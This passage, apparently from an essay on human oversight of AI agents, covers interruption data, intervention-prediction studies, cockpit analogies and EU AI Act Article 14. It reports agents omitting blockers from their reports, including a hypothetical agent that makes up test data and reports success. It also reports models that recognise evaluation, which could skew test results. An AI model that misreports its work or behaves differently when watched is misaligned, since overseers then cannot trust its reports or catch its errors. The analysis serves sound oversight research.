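On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that how often it asks is somewhat related to how hard the task is. As Anthropic acknowledges, this does not show that Claude Code asks at the right moments. The counts also leave out times when it should have asked but did not.

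The agent that deletes the measurements may have no reason to ask first, because the request was clear, the folder was large, and nobody had opened it for months. Like a car that has to request a takeover, the agent has to detect that it has reached a limit, which in this case is information it doesn't have. Asking may not help either, since a user who doesn't remember what the folder contains can't reliably answer "Should I delete output?"

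### Interruption by a watching user

Experienced users rely more on interruption. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40 percent. The share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5 percent to around 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

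The figures fit that interpretation, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike the product probably leave before their 750th session. An interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users caught the actions that mattered. A user who interrupts 9 percent of turns to correct code style might still overlook a deletion. Software is also unusually easy to check, because the user can run it.

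Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions taken by agents its customers had built were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is roughly 8,000 of the 998,481 actions in its sample. An interruption has to come before such an action, because a user who reads the list even a minute late can't undo it.

Interrupting a web agent can work well when someone is watching it. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *CowPilot*, which lets a user pause an agent, reject its next step or take over for a while. In case studies on five common websites, people and the agent together completed 95 percent of tasks, with people doing 15.2 percent of the steps. That figure doesn't include the attention people gave to the agent's steps, which they had to follow closely enough to know when to step in.

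An agent's action can also become wrong because the user changes their mind, even though the agent has done nothing differently. The same can happen on an aircraft when an air traffic controller shortens its route. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how web agents cope when a user adds to, revises or withdraws a request partway through. It does not test whether the user would have interrupted in time.

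### Predicting when a user will step in

If software could predict when a user would intervene, the agent could ask at that moment and otherwise leave the user alone. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 400 runs, in which 20 people each used the CowPilot agent for ten tasks set by the researchers and ten of their own choice.

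Participants stepped in to correct mistakes, help with awkward web pages and steer the agent towards preferences they often had not stated at the start. Someone who asked for toothpaste might think of a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. Some people hardly ever intervened, some stepped in often and handed control back, and others took over late and finished the task themselves.

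The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of these. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy scores Huq and colleagues report.

| Method | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | Needless requests at the other 214 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 |
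| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recorded runs | 8 | 8 |

Huq and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The gain is in percentage points over the same models before training, which were wrong at about four steps in five. The trained model was right at 85.3 percent of steps, but a system that never asks would get the same score and so show the same gain.

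The trained model is still more useful than never asking, because half of its requests came at steps where the user did intervene. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. The general models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. With only 37 interventions to predict, a few different predictions would noticeably change the results.

A larger problem is that the models learned when users intervened, which may differ from when they should have. If a participant failed to notice a bad choice, the data record that step as needing no intervention, and a model that predicted the data perfectly would repeat the oversight. The researchers also left out users who never intervened, so interventions were more common in the test than they would be among all users.

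In a follow-up, 16 people used an agent that asked them only when a model predicted they would intervene. Their ratings were 36.8 percent higher on average than those for the earlier agent. Four of them had taken part before, and nobody was randomly assigned to an agent. The ratings covered experiences such as effort and sense of control, so they can't show whether users caught more of the agent's mistakes.

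### What an agent's report leaves out

A user who has let an agent run for 45 minutes often learns what happened from its report, and uses that report to decide what to check next. Suppose a user asks an agent to test a program on last month's sales records, but the file is missing. The agent makes up some records, runs the tests and reports only that they all passed. The tests did pass, but the user has no reason to look for the missing file and may release a program that nobody has tested on real data.

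In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models were less likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other tests of whether the models behave as intended. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

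The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models, titles its section on the subject "Blocker Deception". A supervisor doesn't need to settle whether the model deceives in any deeper sense, because an omission does the same harm either way. Two tests can't show how often such omissions happen in ordinary work. The instructions are also part of Codex, so an agent that another company builds on the same models would need its own instructions.

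In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects such tests to become more misleading over time. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model reports more fully in what looks like a test, the results will understate the problem.

Users can protect themselves by checking the report against evidence the agent did not write. A list of changed files or the raw output of the tests would show that the sales records were never opened. For a similar reason, the working group on low-speed alerts wanted the alerts to be independent of the autothrottle.

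### What carries over from the cockpit

The evidence on attention carries over best to AI agents. Like people who monitor reliable automation, the testers missed most of the rare events that mattered. The distinction between not looking, not noticing and not understanding is also useful, although the experiment did not separate the three. Fewer prompts might help if most testers never read the command, but if they read it and did not see the danger, the prompt has to explain what the command will do.

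The cockpit timings are only an analogy for AI agents. Asiana 214 kept losing speed while its crew worked out what was wrong, but an agent waiting for approval normally does nothing, so a user can spend an hour finding out what is in the folder. The user needs to respond quickly only when the agent is already acting or when conditions around it are changing, as in financial trading.

Methods that depend on knowing every mode apply only partly to AI agents. An autothrottle has a few modes with fixed rules, which pilots can learn and a computer can search. A language model can respond to the same request with different actions on different days, so nobody can list its states in that way. But the permission system around it has only a small number of settings. A user who thinks the agent will ask before deleting anything, when the checks are off, is in much the same position as a pilot who wrongly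 thinks the autothrottle is holding the speed. Designers could check for this kind of mistake with the methods they use for cockpits.

Cockpit research is of little help in assessing the reports that AI agents write about their own work. Autopilots do not write such reports, so pilots have never had to judge whether one was complete. Airline pilots also train for their task and usually work beside a colleague, while most users of agents have neither the training nor the colleague.

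### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with human oversight. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can get credit. These could include AI agents, though an agent that tidies a programmer's disk would not normally count.

As adopted, the Act applies these rules from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The later dates apply only if the postponement took effect before the original ones arrived.

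Article 14 requires providers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it monitor its operation, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, including to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The first two terms describe departures from how a system normally works, so they don't cover the deletion of the folder. "Unexpected performance" is broader and could cover an automation surprise, but it fits badly if the user expected the deletion and had forgotten about the measurements.

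The provisions on acting do not require an anomaly first. The person must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The person must also be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. For example, if a job had changed since it was advertised, a recruiter could override a ranking that the system had produced exactly as designed.

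So the Act gives people wider powers to intervene than its list of things to detect would suggest. The word "including" allows a broader reading of the duty to support monitoring, and the overseer must also be able to understand the system's limitations and interpret its output correctly. But the Act does not specify how a person should recognise that a normal output is wrong for a particular case. Even with an excellent stop button and alarms for every malfunction, the recruiter might have no sign that the ranking was out of date.

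Article 14 also requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness alone may not help much, since some drivers on the Volvo test track hit the object despite training and reminders.

The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks matter for the same reason that two pilots should not always watch the same instruments.

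The stop procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For an agent, ending the loop may not be enough. If the agent is moving the measurements to another disk and deletes each original before checking the copy, a user who stops it halfway may lose the file being moved. A safer design would copy everything, check the copies and only then delete the original folder, so the user could stop it at any point before the deletion without losing anything.
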